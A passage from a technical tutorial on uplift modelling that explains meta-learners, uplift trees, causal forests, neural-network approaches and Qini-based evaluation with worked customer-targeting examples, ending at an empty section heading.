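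A less obvious drawback is that once Z has replaced the outcome, the classifier generally doesn't use who got the treatment (Li, Tian and Xiang, 2023, *A New Transformation Approach for Uplift Modeling with Binary Outcome*). Suppose the coin tosses put 1,020 members of group B in the treatment group and 980 in the control group, with response rates of exactly 15% and 5%. Comparing the rates still gives 10 points. But Z equals 1 for 153 treated and 931 untreated people, or 54.2% of the total, so the formula gives 8.4 points. The estimate has shifted by 1.6 points because one group has 40 more people than the other, an ordinary imbalance for 2,000 coin tosses.

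Gutierrez and Gérardy show how to extend the idea to groups of unequal size and to outcomes such as spending. The *transformed outcome*, Y*, is the term that each person contributes to the propensity-weighting formula. Its average among people with characteristics x is τ(x), so a model trained to predict Y* from X estimates uplift. With equal assignment, a treated buyer gets +2, an untreated buyer gets −2, and everyone who doesn't buy gets 0. These values are very noisy, and much of the noise comes from differences between customers that are unrelated to the letter.

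### Subtracting what was already predictable

The R-learner removes much of that noise before it looks for an effect. Nie and Wager named it partly after the econometrician Peter Robinson, who used the same subtraction in 1988. It needs the propensity e(x) and the overall average outcome m(x) = E[Y | X = x], which ignores who got the treatment. A person's outcome is

Y = μ₀(X) + W·τ(X) + noise

and the average outcome for such people is m(X) = μ₀(X) + e(X)·τ(X). Subtracting the second line from the first removes μ₀:

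Y − m(X) = (W − e(X))·τ(X) + noise

On the left is how far the outcome differed from what the person's characteristics predicted. W − e(X) is how far their treatment differed from what was likely for them. The uplift τ(X) is the slope that links the two, and the R-learner picks the function τ that minimises the sum over everyone of

[ (Y − m(X)) − (W − e(X))·τ(X) ]²

In the earlier shop example, 80% of frequent customers got a letter. They bought at a rate of 32% with it and 30% without it, so m is 31.6%. The treated customers' rate was 0.4 points above m, with W − e equal to 0.2, and the controls' rate was 1.6 points below m, with W − e equal to −0.8. Dividing each group's difference from m by its W − e gives a slope of two points, which is the true effect. The same calculation for occasional customers also gives two points.

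This method has the advantage that the models for m and e can be complicated while the model for τ stays simple. Nie and Wager tested it on data from a study of telephone calls urging people to vote. The calls had no detectable effect, so Nie and Wager could add an invented one and check whether the method recovered it. They modelled m and e with boosting, which combines many small decision trees into one prediction. The typical error was about 2.2 percentage points when they used a lasso for τ, and about 3.5 when they used boosting for τ as well.

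*Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) gives an equivalent version that is easy to run in standard software: regress (Y − m) / (W − e) on X, weighting each person by (W − e)². The weights offset the large values that the division can produce. If only 1% of one type of customer get the letter, the division multiplies each control's surprise by 100, but that person's weight is only 0.0001. An unweighted version, the U-learner, was unstable in Nie and Wager's simulations.

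The R-learner needs decent estimates of m and e. *Treatment Heterogeneity for Survival Outcomes* (2022) observes that, with equal assignment and an estimate of m close to zero, it gives much the same predictions as the transformed outcome, so the extra step adds almost nothing. The R-learner can also predict the same effect for everyone when groups are very unequal. *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (2026), which covers medical studies where one event can prevent another, reports simulations in which R-learners were among the methods that most often did this.

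### Predicting first, then correcting

The doubly robust learner, or DR-learner, starts with the T-learner's difference and corrects it with each person's prediction error. Kennedy's version gives everyone a *pseudo-outcome*:

φ = μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X) + [ (W − ê(X)) / ( ê(X)(1 − ê(X)) ) ] × (Y − μ̂_W(X))

Here μ̂_W(X) is the prediction for the condition the person was actually in. The last step is an ordinary regression of φ on X.

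For customers with a propensity of 0.5 and predicted response rates of 0.3 with treatment and 0.1 without, the predicted uplift is 0.2. The fraction in square brackets is 0.5/0.25 = 2 for treated customers and −2 for controls. A treated responder therefore gets 0.2 + 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.6, and an untreated non-responder gets 0.2 − 2 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.4.

| Person | Share of their group | Pseudo-outcome |
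|---|---|---|
| Treated, responds | 30% | 1.6 |
| Treated, does not respond | 70% | −0.4 |
| Untreated, responds | 10% | −1.6 |
| Untreated, does not respond | 90% | 0.4 |

The 1.6 can't be that customer's own effect, because no letter can raise a person's chance of buying by 160 percentage points. It is meaningful only when averaged with other customers' values. The average is 0.3 × 1.6 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.2 among treated people and −0.1 × 1.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.2 among untreated people. In each group, the positive and negative values partly offset each other, leaving the uplift. The final regression averages across people with similar characteristics, so there must be enough of them for the extreme values to balance out.

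As with the doubly robust methods mentioned earlier, one wrong ingredient, either the outcome model or the propensity, leaves the average right. Suppose that the true rates are 0.3 and 0.1 and the true propensity is 0.5, and that the analyst gets some of this wrong:

| Treated response rate used (true rate 0.3) | Propensity used (true value 0.5) | Average pseudo-outcome (true uplift 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
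| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.200 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.275 |

A T-learner with the wrong treated rate would give an uplift of 0.4. Even when both the treated rate and the propensity are wrong, the DR-learner is off by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 20 for the T-learner. Kennedy proves more generally that the DR-learner's squared error exceeds that of a regression on the true differences Y(1) − Y(0) by at most an amount proportional to the product of the outcome and propensity models' squared errors. Two fairly good models can therefore give a very good estimate. In a randomised trial the propensity is known, so a poor outcome model adds noise but no bias.

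The guarantee is about averages, so individual pseudo-outcomes can still be enormous. With a propensity of 0.02 instead of 0.5, the treated responder above would get 0.2 + 0.7/0.02 = 35.2, and a few such people can badly distort the final regression. *UpliftBench* (Li, 2026) tested the DR-learner on a benchmark with 672 people, 19% of them treated. Average outcomes ranged from 2 to 41 across versions of the data, but the DR-learner's error sometimes reached the tens of thousands.

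### Why the models must not score their own training data

Both the R-learner and the DR-learner depend on prediction errors, which are usually smaller on the data used to fit a model than on new data. In the extreme case, a very flexible model reproduces every purchase in its training data, so Y − m̂(X) is zero for everybody and the R-learner estimates no effect. The DR-learner's correction is also zero, which leaves a T-learner with two badly overfitted models.

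*Cross-fitting* avoids this. An analyst with 10,000 customers splits them at random into five equal parts, fits the outcome and propensity models to four parts (8,000 people), and applies them to the other 2,000. After doing this once for each part, the analyst has predictions for every customer from models that never used that customer's data, and can fit the uplift model to all 10,000. Nie and Wager typically use five or ten parts.

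Kennedy divides the data more strictly, using one part for the propensity model, another for the outcome models and a third for the final regression. The analyst then rotates the parts' roles and averages the three results. Fitting the propensity and outcome models to different people keeps their errors independent, which gives the error bound its simple product form.

When the sample is small, splitting it leaves few people for fitting each model. With 20 treated people and five parts, each treated-outcome model is fitted to about 16 of them, and an uneven split could leave fewer, so analysts usually keep the treated share the same in every part. The X-learner is less affected because it imputes effects for treated people with a model fitted only to controls, and effects for controls with a model fitted only to treated people.

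### More than one treatment

A company may want to choose between an email, a text message, a discount and doing nothing. An S-learner can take the type of treatment as an input, and a T-learner needs one model per option. *Uplift Modeling for Multiple Treatments with Cost Optimization* (Zhao and Harinen at Uber, 2019) extends the X-learner by comparing each treatment with the control in turn. For treatment j, the estimate from the control group gets the weight e_j / (e_j + e₀), where e_j and e₀ are the chances of getting treatment j and of getting the control. In the R-learner, W, e and τ become lists with one entry per treatment.

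The doubly robust version uses a separate pseudo-outcome for each condition, in the form given by *Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases* (2026). The pseudo-outcome for condition j is μ̂_j(X), plus (Y − μ̂_j(X)) / ê_j(X) if the person was in that condition. Subtracting the control's pseudo-outcome from treatment j's gives the quantity to regress on X. Each added treatment leaves fewer people per condition, which lowers the propensities ê_j(X). *Comparison of meta-learners for estimating multi-valued treatment heterogeneous effects* (2022) derives an error bound for this learner that grows as the smallest propensity falls.

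With several treatments, the result is usually a rule that assigns each person one treatment or none, and *Uplift Modeling with Multiple Treatments and General Response Types* (2017) defines an uplift model as such a rule. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the benefit, because the highest estimate is often the one that error has inflated most.

The option with the largest uplift may also be the wrong choice once costs are included. Suppose a sale earns $20, a free reminder adds 2 percentage points to anyone's chance of buying, and a $5 voucher adds 5 points. For a regular customer with a 30% chance of buying anyway, the expected profit is $6.00 with no contact and $6.40 with the reminder. With the voucher it is only $5.25, because each sale then earns $15. For an occasional customer with a 2% chance of buying anyway, the figures are $0.40, $0.80 and $1.05.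 The voucher reduces profit from regular customers because most of those who redeem it would have paid full price. Zhao and Harinen distinguish costs like the voucher's, which arise only when someone buys, from the fixed cost of sending a message.

### Choosing a method

No single method is best in every setting. Nie and Wager compared several on simulated data. In a randomised trial, all of them did reasonably well. When assignment depended on people's characteristics in a complicated way and the effect was simple, the R-learner stood out. The T-learner did well when outcomes with and without treatment were unrelated, though Nie and Wager consider that situation unusual in practice. Künzel and colleagues suggest the X-learner as a default unless the effect is probably zero for most people, but Singh's result is a reason to test that advice on one's own data.

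The table gives only starting points. Its "Not random" entry assumes the data include every factor that influenced both who got the treatment and how they fared.

| Method | Balance between groups | Sample size | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner | Any, though a rare treatment is easily lost | Small or large, if most effects are near zero | Random; if not random, needs a good outcome model |
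| T-learner | Roughly equal | Large in both groups | Random; if not random, needs two good outcome models |
| X-learner | Very unequal | One large group; the other can be small if the effect is simple | Random; if not random, needs good outcome models |
| Class transformation | Equal, or reweighted to be equal | Large | Random, with known probabilities |
| R-learner | Equal to moderately unequal | Medium to large | Random or not random |
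| DR-learner | Any without propensities near 0 or 1 | Large | Random or not random |

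## Trees, forests and neural networks fitted to the effect itself

Meta-learners rearrange the data given to unmodified prediction software. Other methods change the software so that it searches directly for people whose uplift differs. The decision tree is the simplest case, because only one step of the algorithm has to change.

### Splitting on effects

A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a customer is over 40. The groups at the end are its *leaves*, and everyone in a leaf gets the same prediction. At each step the standard algorithm tries every available question and keeps the one that most reduces the squared prediction error. That is the question with the highest value of

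(n_L × n_R / n²) × (average on the left − average on the right)²

where n_L and n_R are the numbers of people on the two sides and n is their total.

An uplift tree compares the average effect on each side of a split, where an ordinary tree compares average outcomes. The average effect is the treated people's average outcome minus the controls' on the same side. *UTBoost* (2023) shows that maximising the gap in average uplift between the two sides is equivalent to minimising the squared error against each person's own effect, so the algorithm doesn't need the outcome each person would have had in the other group.

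For the four customer groups in the letter example, the main candidates score as follows. Responses are averages over people with and without the letter, and scores are in squared percentage points.

| Split | Average response | Score on outcome | Average uplift | Score on uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D / B, C | 33.8% / 6.0% | 192.5 | −2.5 / +5.0 | 14.1 |
| B / A, C, D | 10.0% / 23.2% | 32.5 | +10.0 / −1.7 | 25.5 |
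| A, B / C, D | 25.3% / 14.5% | 28.9 | +5.5 / −3.0 | 18.1 |
| D / A, B, C | 27.0% / 17.5% | 16.9 | −6.0 / +3.7 | 17.5 |

The best split on outcome separates A and D, who buy often, from B and C, who seldom do, whereas the best split on uplift separates B from everyone else. A second split on uplift separates D, whose uplift is −6 points, from A and C, whose combined uplift is +0.5. That is nearly all the company needs to know. An ordinary tree would also isolate B eventually, but each split leaves fewer people in each group, and on real data the tree may run out of people before it gets that far.

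### Other rules for choosing a split

Marketers tried several rules. *Generalized Causal Tree for Uplift Modeling* (2022) traces them from Hansotia and Rukstales, who used the difference in uplift between the two sides, to Radcliffe and Surry, who used its statistical significance. Piotr Rzepakowski and Szymon Jaroszewicz proposed measuring how far apart the outcome distributions of treated and control people are. If p_k and q_k are the shares of treated and control people with outcome k, two of their measures are

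squared Euclidean distance: Σ (p_k − q_k)²

Kullback–Leibler divergence: Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k)

*Boosting algorithms for uplift modeling* (2018) explains that the rule compares the divergence before and after a split. For a yes-or-no outcome, the Euclidean distance is 2τ². Without the factor of 2, the distance is 1.25² = 1.6 before the split that isolates B and ¼ × 10² + ¾ × 1.67² = 27.1 after it. The gain is 25.5, the same as the score in the table. The two rules agree whenever the treated share is the same on both sides of the split.

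The Kullback–Leibler version gives more weight to effects on rare outcomes. A rise from 5% to 15% scores about three and a half times as much as a rise from 40% to 50%, although both are ten percentage points. Both measures also work for outcomes with more than two categories, such as which of three products a customer buys.

The *causal tree* of Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, also looks for variation in effects but subtracts a penalty for noise:

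(1/N) Σ τ̂(Xᵢ)² − (2/N) Σ over leaves [ S²_treated / p + S²_control / (1 − p) ]

N is the number of people used to build the tree, p is the share treated, and S² is the variance of outcomes in a leaf. The first term grows as the differences between the leaves' effects grow. The second term is a penalty that grows with the number of leaves, because each leaf then has fewer people in it. If 8,000 people are used to build the tree and their estimated effects match the example, isolating B raises the first term by 25.5 and the penalty by 1.1. With 300 people and the same estimated effects, the penalty would rise by 28, which is more than the first term would gain, so the tree would not make the split.

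A rule designed for choosing treatments can pick a different split. The rule in *A Practically Competitive and Provably Consistent Algorithm for Uplift Modeling* (2017) scores a split by how much the expected response would rise if each side got its best treatment. In the example, this rule separates D first, with or without C. D is the only group the letter harms, so it is the only group that gains from not getting it. B's effect is much larger, but B would get the letter anyway.

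### Why the same data should not choose and estimate

Searching for the largest difference creates a bias. Suppose the letter adds 1.25 points for every customer, and the company has 8,000 customers and 20 irrelevant characteristics, each of which splits the list in half. For any one characteristic, the gap in estimated uplift between the halves averages zero, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. The tree keeps the largest of the 20 gaps, which is typically about 2.2 standard errors, or 3.9 points. The company would conclude that the letter adds 3.2 points for one half and subtracts 0.7 points for the other, even though the effect is the same for all customers.

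Athey and Imbens's remedy is *honest estimation*, which uses one half of the data to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effect in each leaf. Because the second half wasn't used to choose the splits, its errors are as likely to narrow the estimated gap between leaves as to widen it. In their simulations, 90% confidence intervals contained the true leaf effect only 80% to 85% of the time when causal trees used the same data for both steps, and about 90% of the time with honest estimation.

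The bias can be large. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) reports simulations in which a search based on many trees wrongly declared a subgroup harmed in 98% of 500 runs. Estimating the effect from the same data used in the search overstated it by 131%.

The honest version's estimates are less accurate on average because each step uses only half the people. When Athey and Imbens let the ordinary version use all 1,000 people for both steps, its squared error was 7% to 24% lower than the honest version's, but its confidence intervals were too narrow.

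Honesty does not prevent very small leaves either. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu, 2025) studied trees with no minimum leaf size in the easiest case, a randomised trial where the effect is the same for everyone. With no real differences to find, the algorithm splits on noise, which produces the most extreme averages in small groups. The tree therefore often separates a few people at the edge of the data, such as the oldest customers. Its error can be very large for those people even when it is small on average. A minimum leaf size reduces the problem, but it can also hide a small group whose effect really is different.

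### From many trees to weights on similar people

A single causal tree is easy to read, and a clinic could print its three or four rules on a card. But a slightly different sample may produce different rules, and a split at age 40 gives people aged 39 and 41 separate effect estimates, even if they are otherwise alike.

A *causal forest* averages the estimates from many trees, which makes them steadier, but it can't be printed on a card like a single tree. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) describes a version in which the computer draws a random subsample for each tree and divides it in two. It then grows an honest tree, using one half to choose the splits and the other to estimate the effects. The halves change from tree to tree, so everyone helps to choose splits in some trees and to estimate effects in others.

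Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016), in *Generalized Random Forests*, use the trees differently, to decide who counts as similar. With B trees, the weight of person i in an estimate for someone with characteristics x is

αᵢ(x) = (1/B) Σ_b [ 1 / (size of the leaf containing x in tree b), if i is in that leaf; otherwise 0 ]

Suppose a forest has four trees, and customer i shares a leaf with x in two of them, one leaf with 10 people and the other with 20. Customer i's weight is ¼ × (1/10 + 1/20) = 0.0375. A customer who never shares a leaf with x gets a weight of zero. The weights add up to 1, and the forest uses them to compare treated and control people around x. Traditional matching also compares neighbours, but the analyst has to define closeness in advance. A forest instead bases closeness on the characteristics that predict the effect in the data, so two customers 30 years apart in age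 may count as close if age makes no difference to how they respond.

As *Variable importance for causal forests* (2023) describes, the software first uses ordinary forests to predict Y and W from X and, like the R-learner, subtracts those predictions from the actual values. It then runs the weighted comparison on the residuals.

Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, question whether forests should be honest by default, as they are in the main software packages. They compared honest and ordinary forests on about 7,000 partly simulated datasets of 4,802 people each. The ordinary forest was more accurate in about three-quarters of them. Where effects varied strongly, the honest forest needed up to 27% more data to be as accurate, because its smaller samples made it harder to find the characteristics that mattered. Where the variation was faintest, it needed about 7%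 less. Hou and Fernández-Loría still favour honest forests for confidence intervals and tests, and suggest that a company could fit a second, ordinary forest to decide whom to target. They add that differences in effect too faint for an ordinary forest to detect may be too faint for any forest.

### When a forest's confidence intervals are valid

Wager and Athey proved that a forest's estimate of τ(x) is approximately normal and centred on the truth in large samples, as standard confidence intervals require. The proof assumes unconfoundedness and propensities that stay away from 0 and 1, as all these methods do. It also assumes that average outcomes with and without treatment change smoothly with x. Each tree must be honest, leave at least a fixed fraction of people on each side of every split, and give every characteristic some chance of being used.

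The last condition is that the subsamples must grow with the sample size n, but more slowly. With ten characteristics and at least a fifth of the people on each side of every split, the formula requires subsamples to grow faster than n^0.986, which is nearly as fast as the data. The condition applies to ever-larger samples, so an analyst cannot use it to judge whether 10,000 people are enough. Cattaneo and colleagues also point out that the balanced-split condition rules out the slivers that cause trouble, so the guarantee does not extend to forests that allow them.

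A valid interval for τ(x) covers the average effect among people with characteristics x, so one person's effect can fall outside it. In one comparison in *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026), the causal forest's interval contained the individual's own effect in only 22% of cases.

Intervals for narrow groups can also be too wide to use. Singh had to fit the causal forest to a tenth of the Criteo advertising data because the full set required too much computing. Of the forest's 95% intervals, 98% included zero and 1.9% lay entirely above it. Singh calls the customers in the second group "confident persuadables". That label overstates the evidence, because about 2.5% of accurate 95% intervals would lie entirely above zero by chance even if the advertising had no effect on anyone.

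### Neural networks with shared layers

A neural network passes a customer's characteristics through layers of adjustable weights, which turn them into a new set of numbers called a *representation*. An uplift model can use the same layers for treated and control customers, so what it learns about buying habits from one group improves its predictions for the other. This helps most when one group is small.

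Belbahri, Gandouet and Kazma (2020), in *Adapting Neural Networks for Uplift Models*, run each customer through the same network twice, once with treatment set to 1 and once with it set to 0. The two outputs are μ̂₁ and μ̂₀. So far this is an S-learner, but the training minimises two errors at once:

(1 − λ) × average of [ Y* − (μ̂₁ − μ̂₀) ]² + λ × error in predicting purchases

Y* is the transformed outcome defined earlier. With λ = 1, the network learns only to predict purchases and may make little use of the letter. It learns only from Y*, which is very noisy, when λ = 0. The analyst chooses a value in between by testing on held-out data.

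Because training on Y* was erratic, the paper also offers a replacement for the first error, in which the network predicts who got the letter from whether they bought. In group B, 15 of every 20 buyers (75%) had received the letter, compared with 47% of non-buyers. The gap between those shares reflects the letter's effect, and training with the replacement was smoother.

Other networks are designed for data in which treatment was not randomised. Some add a penalty for differences between the representations of treated and control people, in order to compare similar groups. Like weighting and matching, this balances only recorded characteristics. Networks also have far more weights than a regression has coefficients, so they generally need large samples, and no one can work out a targeting rule by reading the weights.

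### Training on the ranking itself

A company with a fixed budget mainly needs to rank its customers by uplift. It could therefore train a model directly on the Qini coefficient, which measures how well a model puts the people with the largest uplift first. But the usual training method, which follows the slope towards a better score, doesn't work here because the score changes in jumps. A small change to the model's parameters usually leaves the order of customers, and so the score, unchanged, but occasionally it swaps two customers and the score jumps.

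For the home insurer's renewal calls, Belbahri and colleagues used a search instead. They fitted logistic regressions with lasso penalties of different strengths, tried many sets of coefficients scattered around each solution, and kept the set with the best adjusted score:

adjusted Qini = ρ × max(0, Qini coefficient)

To calculate ρ, they divided customers into bands by predicted uplift and checked whether the observed uplift fell from band to band in the same order. Five bands give ten pairs to compare. If one pair is in the wrong order, ρ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, which lowers the model's score by a fifth.

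The result is a regression with few variables, which an insurance manager can read much more easily than a forest. But the method needs a lot of data. Only 72 of the insurer's control customers cancelled their policies, or about 14 per band if there are five, so a few cancellations either way could reorder the bands. Choosing the best of many candidate models by their scores on the same customers also exaggerates the winner's score, just as choosing the best split exaggerates a tree's effects. A model can also rank customers well but get the effect sizes wrong. Doubling every predicted uplift would leave the Qini coefficient unchanged, but a company that compared the doubled predictions with the price of a phone call would make too many calls.

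## Checking an uplift model when no one's true effect is known

A bank can check a model that predicts purchases by waiting to see who buys, but this doesn't work for an uplift model because the bank sees only one of each customer's two potential outcomes. The natural measure of accuracy would be the average squared difference between the predicted uplift and the true effect τ(x), but no real dataset contains τ(x).

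Analysts can use the transformed outcome Y* in place of the true effect, since the two have the same average. In group B of the letter example, a perfect model predicts an uplift of 0.10 for everyone and has a mean squared error of 0.39 against Y*, which is 2, −2 or 0 for each customer. A model that predicts no effect has an error of 0.40. The difference of 0.01 is correct (it equals 0.10²), but noise in Y* can easily hide it. In *Improving uplift model evaluation on RCT data*, Bokelmann and Lessmann (2022) simulated 10,000 test sets of 5,000 people each. In one setting, a causal forest scored better on this measure than the true effects themselves in 39% of the test sets.

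Most checks look at groups because, as *Boosting algorithms for uplift modeling* points out, nobody can score the prediction for a single person. A group of people with similar predictions contains both treated and control members, and the difference between their average outcomes is the group's observed uplift. The data should come from a randomised trial and from people who weren't used to fit the model.

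### Observed uplift by band

The simplest check is to sort the held-out customers by predicted uplift, from highest to lowest, divide the list into bands, and subtract the control response rate from the treated rate in each band. If the model ranks well, observed uplift falls from the first band to the last. Ranking the four example groups correctly would give observed uplifts of 10, 1, 0 and −6 points, while the response model's order would give 1, −6, 10 and 0.

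Chance can put the bands in the wrong order even when the model is right. With 1,000 treated and 1,000 control customers, group A's observed uplift of 1 point has a standard error of 2.2 points, so A's observed uplift would be lower than C's in about one trial in three.

Fewer, larger bands give steadier estimates but hide detail. Belbahri and colleagues calculate that the best number of bands grows only with the sixth root of the sample size, so doubling the number of bands takes 64 times as many people. They consider the customary five or ten reasonable. They also advise against choosing a model by the order of its bands alone. A model that puts five bands in perfect order with hardly any difference between them would be less useful than one that swaps a pair but has much larger differences.

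### The Qini curve

The Qini curve adds the bands up. For the highest-ranked share of customers, it plots

extra responses = treated responders − (number treated / number of controls) × control responders

with all four counts taken inside that share. The ratio scales the control group to the size of the treatment group. In the trial, group B had 150 responders among 1,000 treated customers and 50 among 1,000 controls, so the first point is 150 − 50 = 100. Adding group A gives 560 − 450 = 110.

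| Share of customers treated | Ranked by uplift | Ranked by response | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 (B) | 10 (A) | 12.5 |
| 50% | 110 (B, A) | −50 (A, D) | 25 |
| 75% | 110 (B, A, C) | 50 (A, D, B) | 37.5 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Every ranking ends at 50, because by then everyone has received a letter. The uplift ranking rises above 50 and falls only when it reaches D, the group that the letter deters.

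The *Qini coefficient* is the area between the curve and the straight line for random order. The uplift ranking is above the line by 87.5, 85 and 72.5 responses at the three inner points, and the points are a quarter of the list apart, so the area is 0.25 × 245 = 61.25. The response ranking differs from the line by −2.5, −75 and 12.5, so its area is −16.25, and the company would do better to choose people at random than to use its response model.

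The curve is an estimate, and Bokelmann and Lessmann give a confidence interval for each point. For the uplift ranking, the 95% intervals are about 100 ± 26 for B, 110 ± 54 for B and A, and 50 ± 70 for everyone. The trial is large enough to show that the letter works on group B but not that it works on average.

### One name, several formulas

On data from the same Criteo advertising trial, Singh reports a best Qini score of 0.376 and Li reports one of 96.9. Nearly all of the difference arises because Singh divides the score by the total number of extra responses from treating everyone, while Li leaves it as a count. Li's test sets each contained roughly 300 extra responses, so Li's score would be about 0.32 on Singh's scale.

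Definitions of the *area under the uplift curve* (AUUC) also vary. *CanniUplift* (2026), a paper on shopping coupons, uses the area under the cumulative curve without subtracting the random line. Li's main version instead uses the running average uplift, which in the example is 10, 5.5, 3.7 and 1.25 points. Multiplying each average by the number of people treated so far gives the Qini curve.

| Formula | Ranked by uplift | Ranked by response |
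|---|---|---|
| Qini, as a count | 61.25 | −16.25 |
| Qini, divided by the number treated (Belbahri and colleagues) | 0.0153 | −0.0041 |
| Qini, divided by total extra responses (Singh) | 1.225 | −0.325 |
| Area under the whole cumulative curve | 86.25 | 8.75 |

The score of 8.75 in the last line is worse than the 25 that random order would score, though it is easy to misread as a modest success. Dividing by the total makes good models look bad when the treatment lowers responses overall, as the home insurer's renewal calls may have done, because the total is then negative. *Causal Ordering Without Effect Estimation* (2022) instead divides the area under the curve by the largest area possible.

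Papers also differ on how to build the ranking. *Learning to rank for uplift modeling* (2020) separates methods that rank treated and control people in one list from those that compare the top tenth of one group with the top tenth of the other. *About evaluation metrics for contextual uplift modeling* (2021) draws the same distinction and concludes that the literature has no unique definition of either curve. Even the Python package pylift contains two versions. Its *Introduction to uplift* scales by the total sizes of the treatment and control groups, and its *Usage* adds an "adjusted" curve that uses the counts inside the targeted share. The two agree when treated and control people are evenly mixed throughout the list and differ when a model puts more treated people near the top.

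A Qini score therefore means little on its own. Readers can use it to rank models scored on the same test data with the same formula, but they need the curve to learn more.

### From a ranking to a decision

A company that can afford only 2,000 letters needs no more than a ranking. To decide how many letters are worth sending, it has to put a value on a response. If a response is worth v and a contact costs c, treating someone pays when

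v × τ(x) > c

Suppose a response is worth 50 and a letter costs 1. The break-even uplift is 1/50, or 2 percentage points, and only group B exceeds it.

| Customers treated | Extra responses | Value | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| B, A | 110 | 5,500 | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| B, A, C | 110 | 5,500 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Everyone | 50 | 2,500 | 4,000 | −1,500 |
| A, D (the response model's choice) | −50 | −2,500 | 2,000 | −4,500 |

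The Qini curve is highest after letters go to both B and A, but profit is highest after letters go to B alone. An average return can hide the loss on A. UpliftML, another Python package, reports incremental return on investment, the extra benefit per unit of extra spending. For B and A together it is 5,500/2,000 = 2.75, which looks good even though the thousand letters to A cost 1,000 and bring in only 500.

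A trial can also estimate the value of a targeting rule directly, with no need to trust the predicted effects. The analyst keeps only the people whose random assignment happened to match what the rule would have done, and weights each by the inverse of the chance of that assignment:

value of a rule = average of [ Y / (chance of the assigned condition), if the assignment matches the rule; otherwise 0 ]

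Under the rule "write only to B", the matching people are the treated members of B and the untreated members of the other groups, and 150 + 400 + 20 + 300 = 870 of them responded. Each response counts double because a coin toss decided who was treated, which gives 1,740 responses among 8,000 people, or 21.75%. Sending nothing gives 19.25%, and writing to A and D gives 18%. The method works for any rule, including a manager's informal one, but it leaves half the sample unused for each rule.

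### When the ranking is right and the effect sizes are wrong

Suppose a model overestimates every customer's uplift by 3 points, so that it predicts 13, 4, 3 and −3 for B, A, C and D. The order doesn't change, so neither does the Qini coefficient or any other score that uses only the order. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) proposes a family of such scores, based on how far the average effect in the top share exceeds the overall average, and stresses that they don't use the predicted values themselves. But a company that applied the 2-point threshold to these predictions would write to B, A and C, and earn 2,500 instead of 4,000.

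A model whose predicted effects match the observed ones is *calibrated*. To measure calibration, Li cuts the test data into ten bands by predicted uplift and averages the absolute gaps between predicted and observed uplift. For the model above, the average gap would be 3 points with unlimited data. In a real trial, part of the gap is always noise, so even a perfect model would show an average gap of about 1.2 points across the four example groups.

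In Li's own results on a trial from the supermarket chain Lenta, class transformation had the best Qini score of the methods that finished, but its predicted effects were off by an average of 41 percentage points. This is probably because the method assumes an even split between treatment and control. In the trial, 75% of customers were treated and 11% responded, and with those figures the uncorrected formula gives an uplift of about −39 points for a treatment that does nothing. A shop that wrote only to customers with a positive predicted uplift would probably have written to almost nobody. With so many people treated, the uncorrected label also ranks customers largely by how likely they are to respond. The method's high Qini score therefore suggests that likely responders in the trial also tended to be the most persuadable.

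A company that can't trust the predicted effect sizes can still choose a cut-off by trying several on one held-out sample, keeping the most profitable, and confirming the result on another. This works when every contact costs the same. Bokelmann and Lessmann note that if some customers cost more to reach than others, the predicted effects themselves have to be accurate, not just their ranking.

### Making the scores less noisy

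Much of the noise in a Qini curve comes from differences between customers that have nothing to do with the treatment. If one band's treated half happens to include more habitual buyers, the band's observed uplift rises. Bokelmann and Lessmann remove the predictable part of those differences by replacing each outcome Y in the test data with

Y − [ (1 − p) μ̂₁(X) + p μ̂₀(X) ]

where p is the share treated. With an even split, the bracket is just the average outcome expected for such a customer. Random assignment means that the subtraction takes the same amount from both groups on average, so it leaves the expected uplift alone. The analyst must fit μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ on the training data, since fitting them on the test data could bias the score.

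In the letter example, subtracting each group's average response would reduce the variance of the overall effect by about 14%, as much as making the test sample about a sixth larger. On real data, the variance of the Qini curve fell by 15% to 25% for an online retailer's coupon trial with 144,630 customers, and by 11% to 14% for the Criteo data. It fell by only 2% to 3% for Hillstrom, a public email marketing trial, because the customers' characteristics were weak predictors of who would respond.

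The same adjustment helps the squared-error measure far more. In the simulation where that measure gave the causal forest a better score than the true effects in 39% of test sets, adjustment reduced the figure to under 5%. Recruiting extra customers with variable outcomes into the trial, as Bokelmann and Lessmann proposed in 2024, also makes both uplift estimates and the evaluation of uplift models more reliable.

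### The Criteo comparison

Singh's study is the largest of the recent comparisons. It uses the Criteo dataset, which has 13.98 million records from randomised advertising, with 12 anonymised characteristics per person. About 4.7% of people visited the advertiser's site. Singh fitted four methods to 80% of the records and tested them on the rest.

| Method | Qini (share of total effect) | Extra visits captured by top 20% |
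|---|---|---|
| S-learner | 0.376 | 77.7% |
| X-learner | 0.362 | 76.0% |
| T-learner | 0.350 | 75.1% |
| Causal forest | 0.252 | not reported |

Any of the first three would be valuable. If the top fifth of people account for 77.7% of the extra visits, contacting one of them produces, on average, about 14 times as many extra visits as contacting someone in the other four-fifths. The choice among the three matters much less, and Singh gives no confidence intervals for the gaps between them.

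Singh could fit the causal forest to only a tenth of the data, so its low score is not a fair measure of the method. The study also covers only visits, leaving purchases, which are what an advertiser usually wants, for later work. Purchases followed in 0.29% of cases. Because the characteristics are anonymous, nobody can tell what kind of person the advertising influenced.

### UpliftBench

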